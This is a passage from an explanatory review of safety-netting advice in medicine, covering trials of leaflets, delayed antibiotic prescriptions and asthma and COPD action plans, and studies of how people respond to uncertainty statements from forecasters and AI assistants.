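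Twelve of the 14 open admissions were about the chest pain. Only one doctor told the man with the headache that he might still have a bleed. Most of these patients would have gone home knowing what to look for but not why.

Many of the doctors had left out the reason on purpose. Some thought mentioning cancer to someone who almost certainly didn't have it would only frighten him. One had seen patients come back again and again for normal tests, and didn't want to "plant that seed in their head". Others wanted patients to know that the diagnosis might be wrong so that they would feel able to return. One of them worried that a patient might never think about his heart again and come back ten years later after a heart attack.

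Doctors can also use fear deliberately. One admitted to being "a bit cheeky" and stressing how serious the illness might be when he thought a patient wouldn't follow up. Some GPs whom Evans and colleagues interviewed did the same. This may well get people back to the surgery, but it also makes the illness seem more likely than it is. An adviser can explain that a symptom matters because it could mean a bleed and still say that a bleed is very unlikely.

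Cox and colleagues found little evidence that admitting uncertainty leads to needless return visits, and no good evidence that it makes people more likely to return when they should. The doctors in their study were talking to an interviewer, so they may have given more careful advice than usual. These doctors named specific symptoms in 87% of their advice, compared with 47% in the recorded GP appointments. Some of that gap probably comes from the cases, which the researchers chose because the diagnosis was uncertain.

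### Fifteen recommendations and two trials

The most detailed guidance on how to give the advice comes from a 2022 realist review by Friedemann Smith and colleagues. A realist review tries to explain why something works, for whom and in what circumstances, instead of averaging its effects across studies. The reviewers read 95 documents, drafted explanations of the form "in this situation, doing this has that effect on the patient, which leads to this outcome", and discussed them with a panel of six primary care professionals and five patients.

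The 15 recommendations rest on a few ideas about how patients think. Doctors should tailor the advice to each patient's risks and worries, because patients then find it more useful and trust the doctor more. Someone who is afraid of bothering the doctor, for instance, may need a follow-up arranged in advance. Doctors should also explain the reason for the plan, including any decision to do nothing for now, because a patient who isn't sent for tests may assume that nothing is wrong.

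The doctor should check that the patient has understood, because some people never ask questions unless invited to. The doctor should also explicitly invite the patient to return, even with the same symptom. Patients in several of these studies said they were afraid of looking like time-wasters if they came back with a problem the doctor had just told them how to manage.

Other, more practical recommendations are to give patients something to look at later, divide spoken advice into short chunks, agree the plan with them and record it properly. Doctors should also safety-net throughout the consultation instead of leaving it to the last 30 seconds. Demonstrations can help too, as parents found the tumbler test, a check for the rash of meningococcal disease, clearer when someone showed it to them than when they only heard or read about it.

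One finding is that parents reacted better when a doctor named the most likely illness and the alternatives than when the doctor only expressed doubt. They may therefore respond better to "This is probably a virus, but it could be the start of pneumonia" than to "I'm not sure what this is", although both admit uncertainty.

All of this is plausible, but very little of it comes from experiments. Of the 95 documents, 64 were research articles, and only two of those were randomised trials. More than half of the research articles were qualitative studies, and the other 31 documents were mostly opinion pieces, websites and reports. Friedemann Smith and colleagues did grade their recommendations, using "offer" for those with strong support and "consider" for those with moderate support. An explicit invitation to return gets an "offer", while checking understanding gets only a "consider". But the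 grades measure how credible the explanation is, not how much good the advice does. A doctor can't tell from them whether following all 15 would prevent more harm than following the best four. (The trials that have tried to measure such effects come in the next section.)

Following all 15 would also take time. The review cites an average of 2.6 extra minutes for consultations in which doctors and patients share decisions. That difference wasn't statistically significant, but it would add up over a day. The review also found no guidance on safety-netting for patients who bring several problems at once. An AI assistant can easily write things down and explain its reasons, but tailoring its advice will be harder if it knows nothing about the person except one typed question.

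### Who has to act?

Safety-netting is passive if the patient has to notice the problem and get back in touch, and active if the clinician arranges the next contact, for instance by booking an appointment. Only one of the hospital doctors in the role-play offered to arrange a review, which isn't surprising, since hospital doctors who see emergencies don't usually see the same patient again.

Fernholm, Wannheden and colleagues (2023) spoke to nine doctors and eight patients or carers in Sweden for *Patients’ and clinicians’ views on the appropriate use of safety-netting advice*, and found a similar divide. Doctors in primary care preferred to book a follow-up rather than hand the responsibility to the patient. Emergency doctors couldn't book one, so they relied on advice. Some found good advice so hard to give that they just told people to come back if they got worse. For older patients with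 several illnesses and many medicines, doctors preferred to book a visit or, if in doubt, admit them.

The Swedish patients had a more basic concern about whether the doctor had listened to them. They described forgetting their questions in the consultation and feeling powerless, and one said that "the silence is always the worst". They also wanted family and patient organisations to help them understand what the doctor had said. They came from patient groups with experience of working with the health service, so less confident patients may find it even harder to question a plan they don't understand.

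Patients in Oxfordshire were willing to take responsibility if the GP gave them clear guidance and they were capable of following it. Problems arose when the GP gave them the responsibility without the guidance. One GP looked at a lump on a man's nose, thought it was nothing, and didn't say when he should come back. The man ignored the lump because a doctor had already seen it. He returned six months later with a tumour that eventually killed him.

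### Vague, dismissive or defensive?

Patients may hear vague advice as a brush-off. Friedemann Smith told Pulse, a magazine for GPs, that many patients feel safety-netting is "a way of getting them out of the door". In *How does safety netting for lung cancer symptoms help patients to reconsult* (Black, van Os and colleagues, 2022), some of the 20 British patients interviewed about symptoms such as a cough or tiredness said much the same. A woman whose GP had told her to ring back if she got worse said she "felt a bit daft" after the call. Patients preferred active follow-up, and some found passive advice so dismissive that it could put them off going back.

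The GPs in the study replied that much of their job is to reassure healthy people who are worried, and that talking about cancer does the opposite. One said patients notice symptoms more often once they have heard a list of them. But the patients' accounts didn't suggest that vagueness had reassured them. Some were more worried because they couldn't tell what the doctor was thinking.

Sometimes the doctor believes there is a clear plan and the patient doesn't know there is one. One GP was treating a woman's cough as possible acid reflux while waiting to see whether it would clear up by itself, as a viral cough would. He thought they had agreed on when she should come back. She said he had suggested nothing for the next few weeks except increasing her medication.

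Black and colleagues use "passive" for advice that is open to later interpretation, such as "call back if it doesn't clear up" without a date. Their interviews can't separate complaints about vague advice from complaints about having to make the next move, so they don't show that patients dislike every plan that leaves that move to them. Fifteen of the 20 patients were also interviewed by phone during the pandemic, when blood tests and follow-up appointments were unusually hard to get. An AI assistant that can't book an appointment can still give a date, as in "Ring the surgery on the 14th if you are still coughing", which leaves the patient to act but is much harder to misread.

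The charge that safety-netting is defensive is partly true. MDU Journal's *Playing it safe*, from a British organisation that defends doctors against legal claims, recommends the advice partly because it lowers the risk of a complaint. Edwards and colleagues surveyed 28 clinicians for their study of phone calls. Fifteen said they gave the advice equally for the patient's sake and for legal protection, and 11 said they gave it mostly for the patient. One Oxfordshire GP said he wouldn't feel bad if a patient delayed until a cancer was inoperable, provided he had done everything he could to bring them back.

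A clear, well-recorded plan protects both the patient and the doctor, so advice given partly for the doctor's protection can still be good. Mixed motives do harm when they change what the doctor says. A doctor who is thinking mainly about a future complaint has a reason to mention every possible danger, but little reason to say which ones are likely. A company that fears being blamed for its chatbot's advice has the same incentive.

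## Does telling patients when to return change what happens to them?

Researchers have run dozens of trials, many of them with parents of sick children, to test whether contingency plans leave patients better off. The results suggest that the plans can reduce unnecessary treatment. It is much harder to tell whether they serve their main purpose, which is to catch serious illnesses that doctors miss.

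### Antibiotics

*Effectiveness of safety-netting approaches for acutely ill children* (Burvenich, Bos and colleagues, 2024) combined 30 studies from 11 countries, 27 of them randomised trials. The studies tested leaflets and booklets, spoken advice, videos and websites, mostly for children with respiratory infections. The paper used network meta-analysis, which lets researchers estimate how two kinds of advice compare even if no trial has compared them directly, as long as other trials link them, for instance by comparing each with usual care.

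The main outcomes were whether the doctor prescribed antibiotics and whether the child took them. Avoiding unnecessary antibiotics is worthwhile, partly because overuse breeds resistant bacteria, but it is a different benefit from catching meningitis in time. Burvenich and colleagues also defined safety-netting broadly enough to include leaflets about antibiotic misuse, some of which may contain no plan.

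| Outcome | Advice, compared with usual care | Odds ratio (95% interval) | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor prescribed antibiotics | Paper | 0.66 (0.53–0.82) | 3 studies, 35,988 participants |
| Doctor prescribed antibiotics | Paper and spoken | 0.40 (0.08–2.00) | 1 study, 36 participants |
| Doctor prescribed antibiotics | Paper, plus asking about parents' concerns | 1.89 (1.34–2.67) | 2 studies, 1,516 participants |
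| Child took antibiotics | Paper | 0.39 (0.27–0.58) | 1 study, 509 participants |
| Family made a return visit | Paper | 0.74 (0.63–0.87) | 2 studies, 17,345 participants |

An odds ratio below 1 means the outcome was less common with the advice. If doctors normally prescribe antibiotics to 30 children in 100, an odds ratio of 0.66 means they would prescribe them to about 22 in 100 with the advice.

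Burvenich and colleagues rate the certainty of that 0.66 as very low, partly because results from the three studies varied a lot. "Paper" also covers quite different leaflets. In one trial, giving doctors a booklet about fever had no clear effect on prescribing (odds ratio 0.90, interval 0.79 to 1.02). Prescribing was lower when doctors used the booklet (0.83), but they may have used it mainly when they had already decided against antibiotics.

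Written and spoken advice together ranked first for reducing prescriptions. That ranking means very little, because there were 36 participants and the interval ran from a huge reduction in the odds to a doubling.

Surprisingly, doctors prescribed more antibiotics when they gave parents a leaflet and asked about their concerns. Perhaps the doctors took a worried answer as a request for antibiotics. Friedemann Smith and colleagues recommend tailoring advice to patients' worries. That may still be right, but an adviser who asks about someone's fears has to avoid simply giving in to them.

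A large Belgian trial has since tested a booklet as part of a package (Verbakel, Burvenich and colleagues, 2025, *A clinical decision tool including a decision tree, point-of-care testing of CRP*). It randomised 171 practices, which recruited 6,750 acutely ill children. Doctors in the intervention group considered whether they had a gut feeling that something was wrong, whether the child was short of breath, and whether the child's temperature had reached 40°C. If any answer was yes, or if they were considering antibiotics anyway, they were supposed to do a finger-prick blood test for CRP, a protein that rises with inflammation. Parents also received a booklet describing the normal course of the illness and the signs that called for medical care.

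These doctors prescribed antibiotics to 16% of children at the first visit, compared with 22% in the usual-care group. Children recovered equally fast in both groups, and 26% in each came back for a follow-up visit.

Nobody knows how much of this was due to the booklet. Two earlier British trials of other packages found no reduction in prescribing for children. Verbakel and colleagues suggest this may be because those packages lacked the blood test or a validated set of questions. If so, the booklet was not the main cause. But a French trial that used the blood test without the questions or a booklet also found no reduction.

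Prescribing may have fallen because doctors feel safer doing nothing today if the parents know what would change the plan. An AI assistant can't usually prescribe antibiotics, but it can send everybody to a doctor as a precaution. A contingency plan might reduce such unnecessary referrals in the same way, though these trials didn't test that.

### Is a return visit good or bad?

Advice on paper also reduced return visits, which Burvenich and colleagues count as a benefit. It may be, but the total number of visits doesn't show which patients stayed at home.

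Suppose that doctors send home 1,000 children, ten of whom are seriously ill. Without a leaflet, 200 children come back, including five of the ten. With one leaflet, 150 come back, including all ten. With another, 150 come back, including only two of the ten. Both leaflets have an odds ratio of about 0.7 for return visits, but the second is dangerous because three more seriously ill children stay home than would without a leaflet.

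*Tools for 'safety netting' in common paediatric illnesses* (de Vos-Kerkhof, Geurts and colleagues, 2015), a systematic review of research in children's emergency care, has the same problem. It treats return visits as a sign that the safety net may have failed, but a parent who spots a warning sign and comes straight back has used the advice as intended. De Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues acknowledge that hospital admission after a return visit would be a better measure, but it is too uncommon to study easily.

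The evidence in the review conflicts. Of its 58 studies, 18 were about what hospitals did after sending children home, and most of the rest were about which children come back. Four studies linked safety-netting advice with fewer return visits, and two found no effect. In one study, a video about managing fever taught parents more about fever but didn't reduce their use of the emergency department. The review also found a gap in research on time limits, so it doesn't show whether "come back in two days" works better than "come back if you're worried".

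### Knowledge, satisfaction and anxiety

In the network meta-analysis, parents knew more about their child's illness after videos, websites or spoken advice (odds ratios between 2.3 and 4.5), but paper leaflets did not clearly improve their knowledge. Leaflets may therefore reduce prescribing by changing what the doctor does rather than by teaching parents. However, different studies measured knowledge and prescribing, so the comparison is only suggestive.

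Videos and interactive web pages may also have made parents more satisfied, although the results for videos conflicted. The interval for paper ran from 0.48 to 7.08, so parents could have liked it much less or much more than usual care.

Burvenich and colleagues described the results for anxiety without pooling them, so there is no comparable figure. Some GPs fear that a list of symptoms will make healthy people worry, and the pooled results don't show whether it does.

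### Prescriptions to use only if needed

Doctors sometimes give a patient a prescription for antibiotics but advise waiting a few days before using it. In a British trial of people with sore throats, patients were to fill the prescription only if their symptoms hadn't started to settle after three days. This is a contingency plan with a default action, a trigger and a time limit. Acting on the trigger is unusually easy because the patient may already have the prescription.

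*Delayed antibiotic prescribing for respiratory tract infections* (Stuart, Hounkpatin and colleagues, 2021) uses the original records of 55,682 patients from nine randomised trials and four observational studies, though only 3,812 of the patients were in the trials. Two to four days after the visit, patients with delayed prescriptions felt no worse on average than those who had received antibiotics immediately or not at all. Their symptoms lasted 11.4 days, compared with 10.9 days for patients given antibiotics immediately. Children under five scored a tenth of a point worse on a seven-point scale with a delayed prescription.

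Delayed prescriptions reduce antibiotic use. Across trials, about 30% of patients given a delayed prescription reported taking antibiotics, compared with 93% of those given an immediate prescription.

Some patients probably took the antibiotics on the first evening, before the trigger could occur, and others may have felt terrible on day five and still not taken them. The overall 30% doesn't separate these groups from patients who followed the plan, so it doesn't show whether follow-through reaches the 66% that the plan in the earlier illness example needed.

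A doctor who prescribes nothing can still say "come back if you don't get better", which is also a contingency plan, but the patient needs another appointment to act on it. In trials that compared delayed prescriptions with no prescription, 27% of patients with a delayed prescription took antibiotics, compared with 13% of those without one. People seem more likely to act on a plan when doing so is easier. Most of the extra antibiotics were probably unnecessary, since symptoms were much the same either way, but for a more dangerous illness, making it easier to act would be an advantage.

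Delayed prescriptions may also prevent some return visits. In the pooled data, 13% of patients given a delayed prescription came back, compared with 17% of those given no antibiotics. Most of that difference comes from the observational studies, in which doctors chose which treatment each patient got. In the trials alone, the odds ratio was 0.92, with an interval of 0.67 to 1.26, so there may be no effect.

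Patients seem to like delayed prescriptions. In trials, 87% of patients given one were satisfied, compared with 82% of those given none. Satisfaction was slightly higher with immediate antibiotics than with delayed ones (91% against 86%), but that difference could easily be due to chance. This is mildly encouraging for advisers who worry that people will resent conditional answers. But a delayed prescription gives patients something to take home besides advice, which a chatbot doesn't.

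### Written action plans

People with asthma or chronic lung disease have repeated attacks, so their doctors can write down in advance what to do about the next one. A written action plan for asthma lists the person's usual medicines and explains how to respond if symptoms increase and when to get help. The plan often comes with regular check-ups and lessons about the disease, so if patients then do better, the plan, the check-ups or the lessons could be the reason.

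Gatheral, Rushton and colleagues (2017), in *Personalised asthma action plans for adults with asthma*, tried to measure the effect of the plan itself. They found 11 trials that compared a plan with no plan, and four that compared a plan plus education with education alone. Without a plan, 82 people in 1,000 had an attack that led to an emergency department visit or hospital admission. With a plan, the estimate was 63, with an interval of 39 to 100. So plans might halve the number of these emergencies or increase it somewhat.

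The other comparison should be the cleaner test, because both groups get the same teaching. But only one trial, with 70 participants, reported emergency visits and hospital stays, and its odds ratio was 1.08 (interval 0.27 to 4.32). Gatheral and colleagues found no clear benefit or harm from the plan in either comparison, and rated the evidence as low or very low quality. They estimated that a reliable answer on emergencies would need over 4,000 people, while the trials comparing a plan with no plan had 1,385 in total.

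The results are better for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a lung disease commonly caused by smoking. Seven trials with 1,550 patients compared an action plan plus a single short teaching session with usual care. In the two trials that reported hospital admissions over a year, with 897 patients, the plan and session reduced the odds of admission by 31%. Doctors would have to give them to about 19 people to keep one out of hospital, although the confidence interval runs from 11 to 201. Visits to emergency departments also fell.

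This is the best evidence here that a contingency plan can prevent serious harm as well as unnecessary treatment. The teaching was brief, so the plan itself probably accounts for much of the benefit, though the trials can't rule out an effect from the rest of the package. The downside was that patients with a plan took more steroids and about two extra courses of antibiotics a year. The effect on deaths was unclear. The trials found no improvement in anxiety or depression, but that evidence was weak.

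Plans may have worked better in COPD partly because there were more hospital admissions to prevent. The figures imply that about one in five COPD patients without a plan went into hospital within a year. Many COPD patients also had the medicines at home or a prescription ready, so they could act as soon as they noticed a change.

These patients differ from most people who ask a chatbot about a headache. They have had COPD for years, they know what a bad day feels like, and a clinician has gone through the plan with them. Someone who reads a list of warning signs once, about a symptom they have never had before, is more like a parent with a leaflet. The COPD results may apply better to people who ask about a recurring problem, such as migraines or a boiler that loses pressure every winter.

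### Calls, messages and software

A plan doesn't help a patient who forgets it, so some services check on patients instead of waiting to hear from them. In one COPD trial with 743 patients, an action plan with follow-up phone calls reduced the combined rate of hospital stays and emergency visits by 41%. But the comparison group had neither the plan nor the calls, and comparisons between trials couldn't show whether the calls added anything.

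Evidence on follow-up calls after a child's visit to an emergency department is mixed. De Vos-Kerkhof and colleagues cite one study that found the calls were a good way to give parents information, deal with remaining symptoms and spot complications. Another study's conclusion was more cautious because staff had only moderate success in reaching families. An automated message would cost less to send, but a service would still have to decide what to do about people who don't reply, since the child could be fine or the family could already be in an ambulance.

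GPs can also use software to keep track of patients. *Harnessing the Electronic Health Care Record to Optimize Patient Safety* (Black, Bhuiya and colleagues, 2022) describes tools that text reminders to patients, or alert a doctor when someone hasn't come back within the expected time. The alerts are important because a missed time limit is enough to trigger them, without the patient having to notice anything.

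As of 2022, nobody had tested these tools with a study design strong enough to show that they prevent errors. Black, Bhuiya and colleagues found two evaluations of C the Signs, a program that helps English GPs to recognise and follow up possible cancers. One reported that areas using it detected more cancers than areas that didn't. The other, an independent evaluation, found only limited evidence of better detection and was inconclusive about whether referrals had changed. Areas that buy such software may already have been more focused on cancer, so a simple comparison between areas can't show whether the software improved detection.

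### Why harm averted is so hard to count

In the data that Stuart and colleagues pooled, about 0.6% of patients who received no antibiotics later went into hospital or died. To test whether better advice reduces such a rare outcome from $p_1$ to $p_2$, a trial needs roughly this many people in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

The 7.85 is the standard value for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect at the usual 5% significance level. If advice halved the rate from 0.6% to 0.3%, the trial would need about 7,800 people per group. A more realistic cut of a quarter would require about 36,000 per group, or 73,000 in all.

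A quarter is more realistic because advice can help only some of the people who are seriously ill. If 60 of 10,000 patients become seriously ill and 90% of them develop the trigger, as in the earlier illness example, 54 people will have it. If half of those 54 would have sought help anyway, the advice can change what happens to at most 27 people, and only if all of them follow it.

Trials of doctors' advice usually need to be larger still. A doctor who has learned a new way of giving advice can't easily go back to the old way for half of their patients, so researchers often randomise whole practices. Patients in the same practice tend to have similar outcomes, so each one adds less information. Verbakel and colleagues expected 50 children per practice and a correlation of 0.063 between them, which multiplies the required sample by about four. That correlation was for antibiotic prescribing.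 It is probably lower for serious illness, which depends less on the doctor's habits.

Existing trials are far too small by this standard. In the randomised trials of delayed against immediate antibiotics, the odds ratio for hospital admission or death was 1.25, with an interval of 0.38 to 4.16. Delaying antibiotics could therefore have done anything from preventing most of these complications to quadrupling them. Stuart and colleagues call delayed prescribing safe for most patients. The observational data make that plausible, but the trials alone can't establish it.

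In the Belgian trial, a smaller share of children in the intervention group went into hospital in the month after the first visit (25 of 2,988, compared with 53 of 3,762 in the usual-care group). This may mean the intervention prevented some harm, but Verbakel and colleagues had not designed the trial to test this difference. Doctors in the intervention group also referred more children to hospital at the first visit (24 against 13), so any benefit may have come partly from spotting illness sooner, not just from the booklet.

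Hospital admissions are also hard to interpret, because a good plan might raise or lower them. It might raise them by bringing back a child with pneumonia who would otherwise have stayed at home, or lower them by bringing the child back early enough to be treated at home. Researchers would have to look at how ill patients were when they arrived, or at deaths and lasting damage, which are even rarer than admissions.

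The effect of safety-netting is also hard to measure because usual care already includes a good deal of it. Edwards and colleagues recorded GP appointments and found that doctors gave some conditional advice in nearly two-thirds of them. A trial that adds a leaflet therefore mostly compares better advice with ordinary advice, and will underestimate how much advice helps compared with none. Few ethics committees would allow a trial with a no-advice group, because doctors would be forbidden to mention warning signs.

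Trials of this size would probably have missed a worthwhile benefit, so the lack of a conclusive trial is only weak evidence against contingency plans, though it isn't evidence for them either. For a one-off illness, the case that a plan prevents serious harm still rests mostly on the reasoning that someone who knows the danger signs is more likely to act on them.

A popular AI assistant could reach 73,000 people with a cough much faster than any group of clinics could, and its developer could randomise them individually. The hard part would be finding out which of them were later admitted to hospital.

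## How do people respond when an adviser states uncertainty?

An unsure adviser can say "this is probably nothing" or "there's a 2% chance this is serious" and let the person decide what to do. This is quicker than writing a contingency plan. Psychologists have tested how people respond to such statements in climate reports, official statistics and weather forecasts, and more recently in the answers of AI systems.

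### How likely is "very likely"?

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary for uncertainty, in which "very likely" means a probability of at least 90%. In *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, Budescu, Por and colleagues tested this vocabulary on members of the public in 24 countries and 17 languages, and found that people took the phrases to mean probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to Grist, an American environmental news site, readers took "very likely" to mean anything from 55% to 90%.

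Even when the researchers showed people the IPCC's numerical definitions, only 40% gave percentages that matched them, Verma, Howgego and Padma reported for the news site SciDev.Net. Budescu told them that people's own views about the climate may have influenced their answers. The same probably happens with medical advice, since someone convinced that their headache is a tumour will interpret "unlikely" differently from someone who is never ill. Budescu (2016) proposed that the IPCC put numbers next to its words, as in "Likely (65%-75%)", and narrow the range where the evidence allows.

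Language models and people differ in how much uncertainty they attach to phrases like "very likely", according to *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026), so AI assistants may add another source of confusion.

A contingency plan has this problem too, because it opens with a judgement such as "very probably a minor bump". But a reader who takes that to mean 60% still knows to go to A&E if they vomit.

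### Does admitting doubt cost trust?

Many experts worry that people will trust them less if they admit uncertainty. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) tested this in five experiments with 5,780 people. In the first, people read a short text about unemployment, tigers in India or global warming. Some saw only a single figure, such as 1,484,000 unemployed. Others saw the figure with a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000) or with a statement that it "could be somewhat higher or lower".

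The table pools the four online experiments. The effects are differences between group averages, measured in standard deviations. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

| Effect compared with a single figure | Range | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the source | −0.03 | −0.21 |

The sentence reduced trust more than the range did. It is close to a pure hedge because it admits doubt without indicating how large the error might be, and readers may have assumed the error was large. In the fifth experiment, 1,531 readers of the live BBC News website answered questions about an article on unemployment. A range made the figure seem slightly more uncertain but had no detectable effect on trust.

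People noticed that there was uncertainty but were poor at judging how much. Doubling or halving the range, or replacing "somewhat" with "slightly" or "a lot", hardly changed how uncertain the number seemed. The word "estimated" on its own had no noticeable effect.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, since people should trust a number less if it could be wrong. But no format increased trust, so advisers shouldn't expect to gain trust by being honest about uncertainty. These experiments were about official statistics, and people may react more strongly to uncertainty about their own health or the future. *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust* cites a study in which people who saw a range for future COVID-19 deaths had less trust in scientists generally than people who saw a single number.

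### Salting the roads

Trust matters less than whether people make better decisions. Weather researchers can test this directly by inventing a task in which the right decision is known. Joslyn and LeClerc (2012) reported the result stated in their title, *Uncertainty Forecasts Improve Weather-Related Decisions and Attenuate the Effects of Forecast Error*. LeClerc's doctoral thesis, *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), describes the task and several later versions of it.

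Students at the University of Washington played the manager of a road maintenance company for 120 virtual winter days, and those who did well earned a few real dollars. Each day they could spend \$1,000 on salting the roads or risk a \$6,000 penalty if the temperature fell to freezing. The penalty was six times the cost of salting, so they should have salted whenever the chance of freezing was at least one in six, or about 17%.

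Everyone saw a forecast of the night's lowest temperature. One group saw only that. Another also saw the probability of freezing ("a 20% chance"), and a third saw it as a frequency ("20 out of 100 days like this"). The last group got a computer's recommendation on whether to salt, which always followed the 17% rule.

Students who had only the temperature had an average expected loss of about \$330 a day compared with perfect play. The loss was \$223 for students given a probability and \$205 for those given a frequency. Students given the recommendation lost \$293, which was not reliably better than having only the temperature. Together, the probability and frequency groups salted on 16% of the days when salting wasn't worthwhile, compared with 26% for the other two groups. When salting was worthwhile, they salted on 77% of days, compared with 70% for the others. The probability and frequency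 groups also trusted the forecasts more.

However, the numbers helped only students who began with the more accurate forecasts. Students who began with a run of poor forecasts did about equally badly in every group. When the chance of freezing was between 17% and 23%, students should have salted every time, but those with numbers did so less often than the others, presumably because the risk looked too small to bother with.

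LeClerc asked the students how they had decided. Most of those given numbers didn't describe a cut-off, but the ones who did said they salted when the probability was above roughly 30%, almost twice the correct cut-off. Only two of the 155 mentioned weighing the cost of salting against the penalty.

Joslyn (2021) reports in *Uncertainty Information & Non-Expert Decisions* that the benefits of numerical forecasts don't depend on higher education, although university students may be better with numbers than most people.

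### When the adviser is an AI

In the salting game, LeClerc made sure that it froze about as often as the forecasts implied. People who consult an AI have no guarantee that its probabilities are as reliable.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) examines whether an AI's expressions of doubt help a human partner catch its mistakes. In the study's puzzle, a person describes a piece ("the pink spiral") and an AI tries to pick it out from 24 similar ones. The researchers showed 210 people recordings of these games and asked whether they would accept the AI's latest move. The AI had chosen the right piece only 36% of the time, but most participants couldn't see which piece it chose.

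| What participants saw | Accepted wrong moves | Accepted correct moves |
|---|---|---|
| The AI's original message | 78% | 79% |
| Message and a precise description of the piece | 57% | 79% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 36% | 74% |
| The same, with hedges where the AI's own confidence was low | 50% | 60% |
| The original message and a view of the board | 30% | 65% |

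People couldn't tell good moves from bad ones with the original messages. Well-placed hedges helped them about as much as seeing the board did, but the researchers could place them well only because they already knew which moves were wrong.

A real assistant would have to use its own confidence to decide where to hedge, and hedges placed that way did not reliably improve on the description alone. These hedges also reduced acceptance of correct moves from 87% to 49%.

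The AI's confidence hardly distinguished right moves from wrong ones, so it was a poor guide. The usual measure is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer comes with more stated uncertainty than a randomly chosen right one. A perfect signal scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. Three OpenAI models scored between 0.55 and 0.66, and the score was 0.5 for the moves that participants judged. GPT-4.1 made those moves, but the newer GPT-5.5 had the same weakness. Lookalike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the stated uncertainty, because the models often confidently chose the wrong lookalike. Something similar could happen with two illnesses that start with the same symptoms.

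The plain description deserves more attention than the hedges. It reduced acceptance of wrong moves by 21 percentage points and barely reduced acceptance of correct ones, even though the AI could not tell which moves were wrong. It worked because people could compare the description with what they had asked for. A contingency plan's trigger has the same advantage, because people can check for it themselves.

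Showing people an AI's confidence has had disappointing results too. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, along with an AI's answers, half of which were wrong. Some participants saw a confidence score for the whole answer, others saw one for each step of the reasoning, and others saw shading on lower-confidence words. None of these displays improved participants' accuracy, which was 66% without them and between 62% and 65% with them.

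Some of the displays had unhelpful effects. Shaded words made people agree with the AI more often (73% of the time, compared with 67%). People who saw a score for each step opened the AI's links on 32% of questions instead of 56%, perhaps because they treated the scores as a substitute for checking. The model was small and probably overconfident, so better scores might have done more good.

People can learn to correct for an overconfident AI with enough practice. *Learning to Trust* (Li and Steyvers, 2026) tested 200 people, who judged from an AI's stated confidence whether its answers were right and found out immediately each time. At the start, they assumed that an AI reporting 50% confidence was right about 65% of the time. With an overconfident AI, participants' accuracy rose from 55% in the first ten rounds to 87% in the last ten of 50. When the scores were reversed, so that high confidence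 meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% of participants never really learned the pattern. Someone asking an AI about a headache has had little of this practice, and may never find out whether the answer was right.

Other research suggests that people respond to more than the stated figure. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), the AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched to its answer, but the quality of its explanation made a substantial difference. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that people rely too much on models that sound surer than they should, in English and in other languages.

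An earlier study by Kim, Liao and colleagues, in 2024, compared confident AI answers with ones that began "I'm not sure, but..." According to Villavicencio and colleagues, this first-person hedge made people rely less on the model when it was wrong, and impersonal doubt ("there is an uncertainty, but...") had a weaker effect. According to Poelitz and colleagues, the hedge made people accept the answers less overall, without improving accuracy. In both accounts, "I'm not sure" makes people rely on the answer less, which is useful only if they then do something better.

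People often can't judge the cases an AI is unsure about. Poelitz and colleagues also cite a 2020 experiment in which confidence scores affected which recommendations people accepted but didn't improve their decisions, because people struggled with the same cases as the AI. Similarly, if an assistant is unsure whether a headache is serious, most people who ask it won't know either.

### Is a plan better than a probability?

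The main argument for giving people a plan rather than a probability is that few of them will do the calculations needed to use the probability. In the earlier illness example, someone with a 2% chance of serious illness was better off going for care than staying at home without a plan. The students who described a cut-off in the salting game wouldn't act below about 30%. Someone who applied the same cut-off to their health would stay at home when told their risk was 2%.

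The number also goes out of date. In the example, the trigger appears in 90% of serious cases and 10% of harmless ones, so once it appears the probability becomes

$$\Pr(\text{serious} \mid \text{trigger}) = \frac{0.02 \times 0.9}{0.02 \times 0.9 + 0.98 \times 0.1} \approx 16\%$$

Few people will work this out at two in the morning, and those who do might still think 16% is low enough to ignore. An adviser who says "if you vomit, go to A&E" has already updated the probability and weighed the consequences.

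The main argument for giving a number is that deciding how bad each kind of mistake would be is a value judgement, and the person should get to make it. Telling someone with a 2% risk to stay at home unless the trigger appears makes sense only if a missed illness is no worse than about 350 wasted trips. A person whose brother died of a brain haemorrhage might well think it is worse, but they couldn't tell from a plan without the odds that there was anything to decide.

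The trigger involves much less hidden value judgement. At 16%, going for care is worthwhile unless the trip is about 14 times as burdensome as the example assumes, so nearly everyone should go, whatever their values. The value judgement mostly affects the default action, so the odds are most useful there.

Plans are also longer than verdicts, and longer advice can be more persuasive. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which longer explanations made 301 participants more confident in an AI's answers but no better at spotting the wrong ones. A detailed plan could make a mistaken "this is very probably minor" more convincing, although it would at least list the signs that would reveal the mistake.

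None of these experiments compares a contingency plan with a probability. The closest is the salting game, in which some students got a probability and others got a recommendation that took the costs into account. Students given the probability did better, though the difference could be due to chance. In a second experiment, LeClerc explained to some students how the computer reached its recommendations, or why following them would give better results in the long run. Neither explanation improved their overall results or their trust. The recommendation alone did help somewhat. When the risk was close to the cut-off, students who got it without an explanation made the wrong choice on 35% of days, compared with 41% for students who got no recommendation.

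Students ignored good advice partly because it often seemed wrong. The computer recommended salting on 42 of the 60 days with more accurate forecasts, but there was a freeze on only 17 of them. On average, students followed the advice for three days before giving up.

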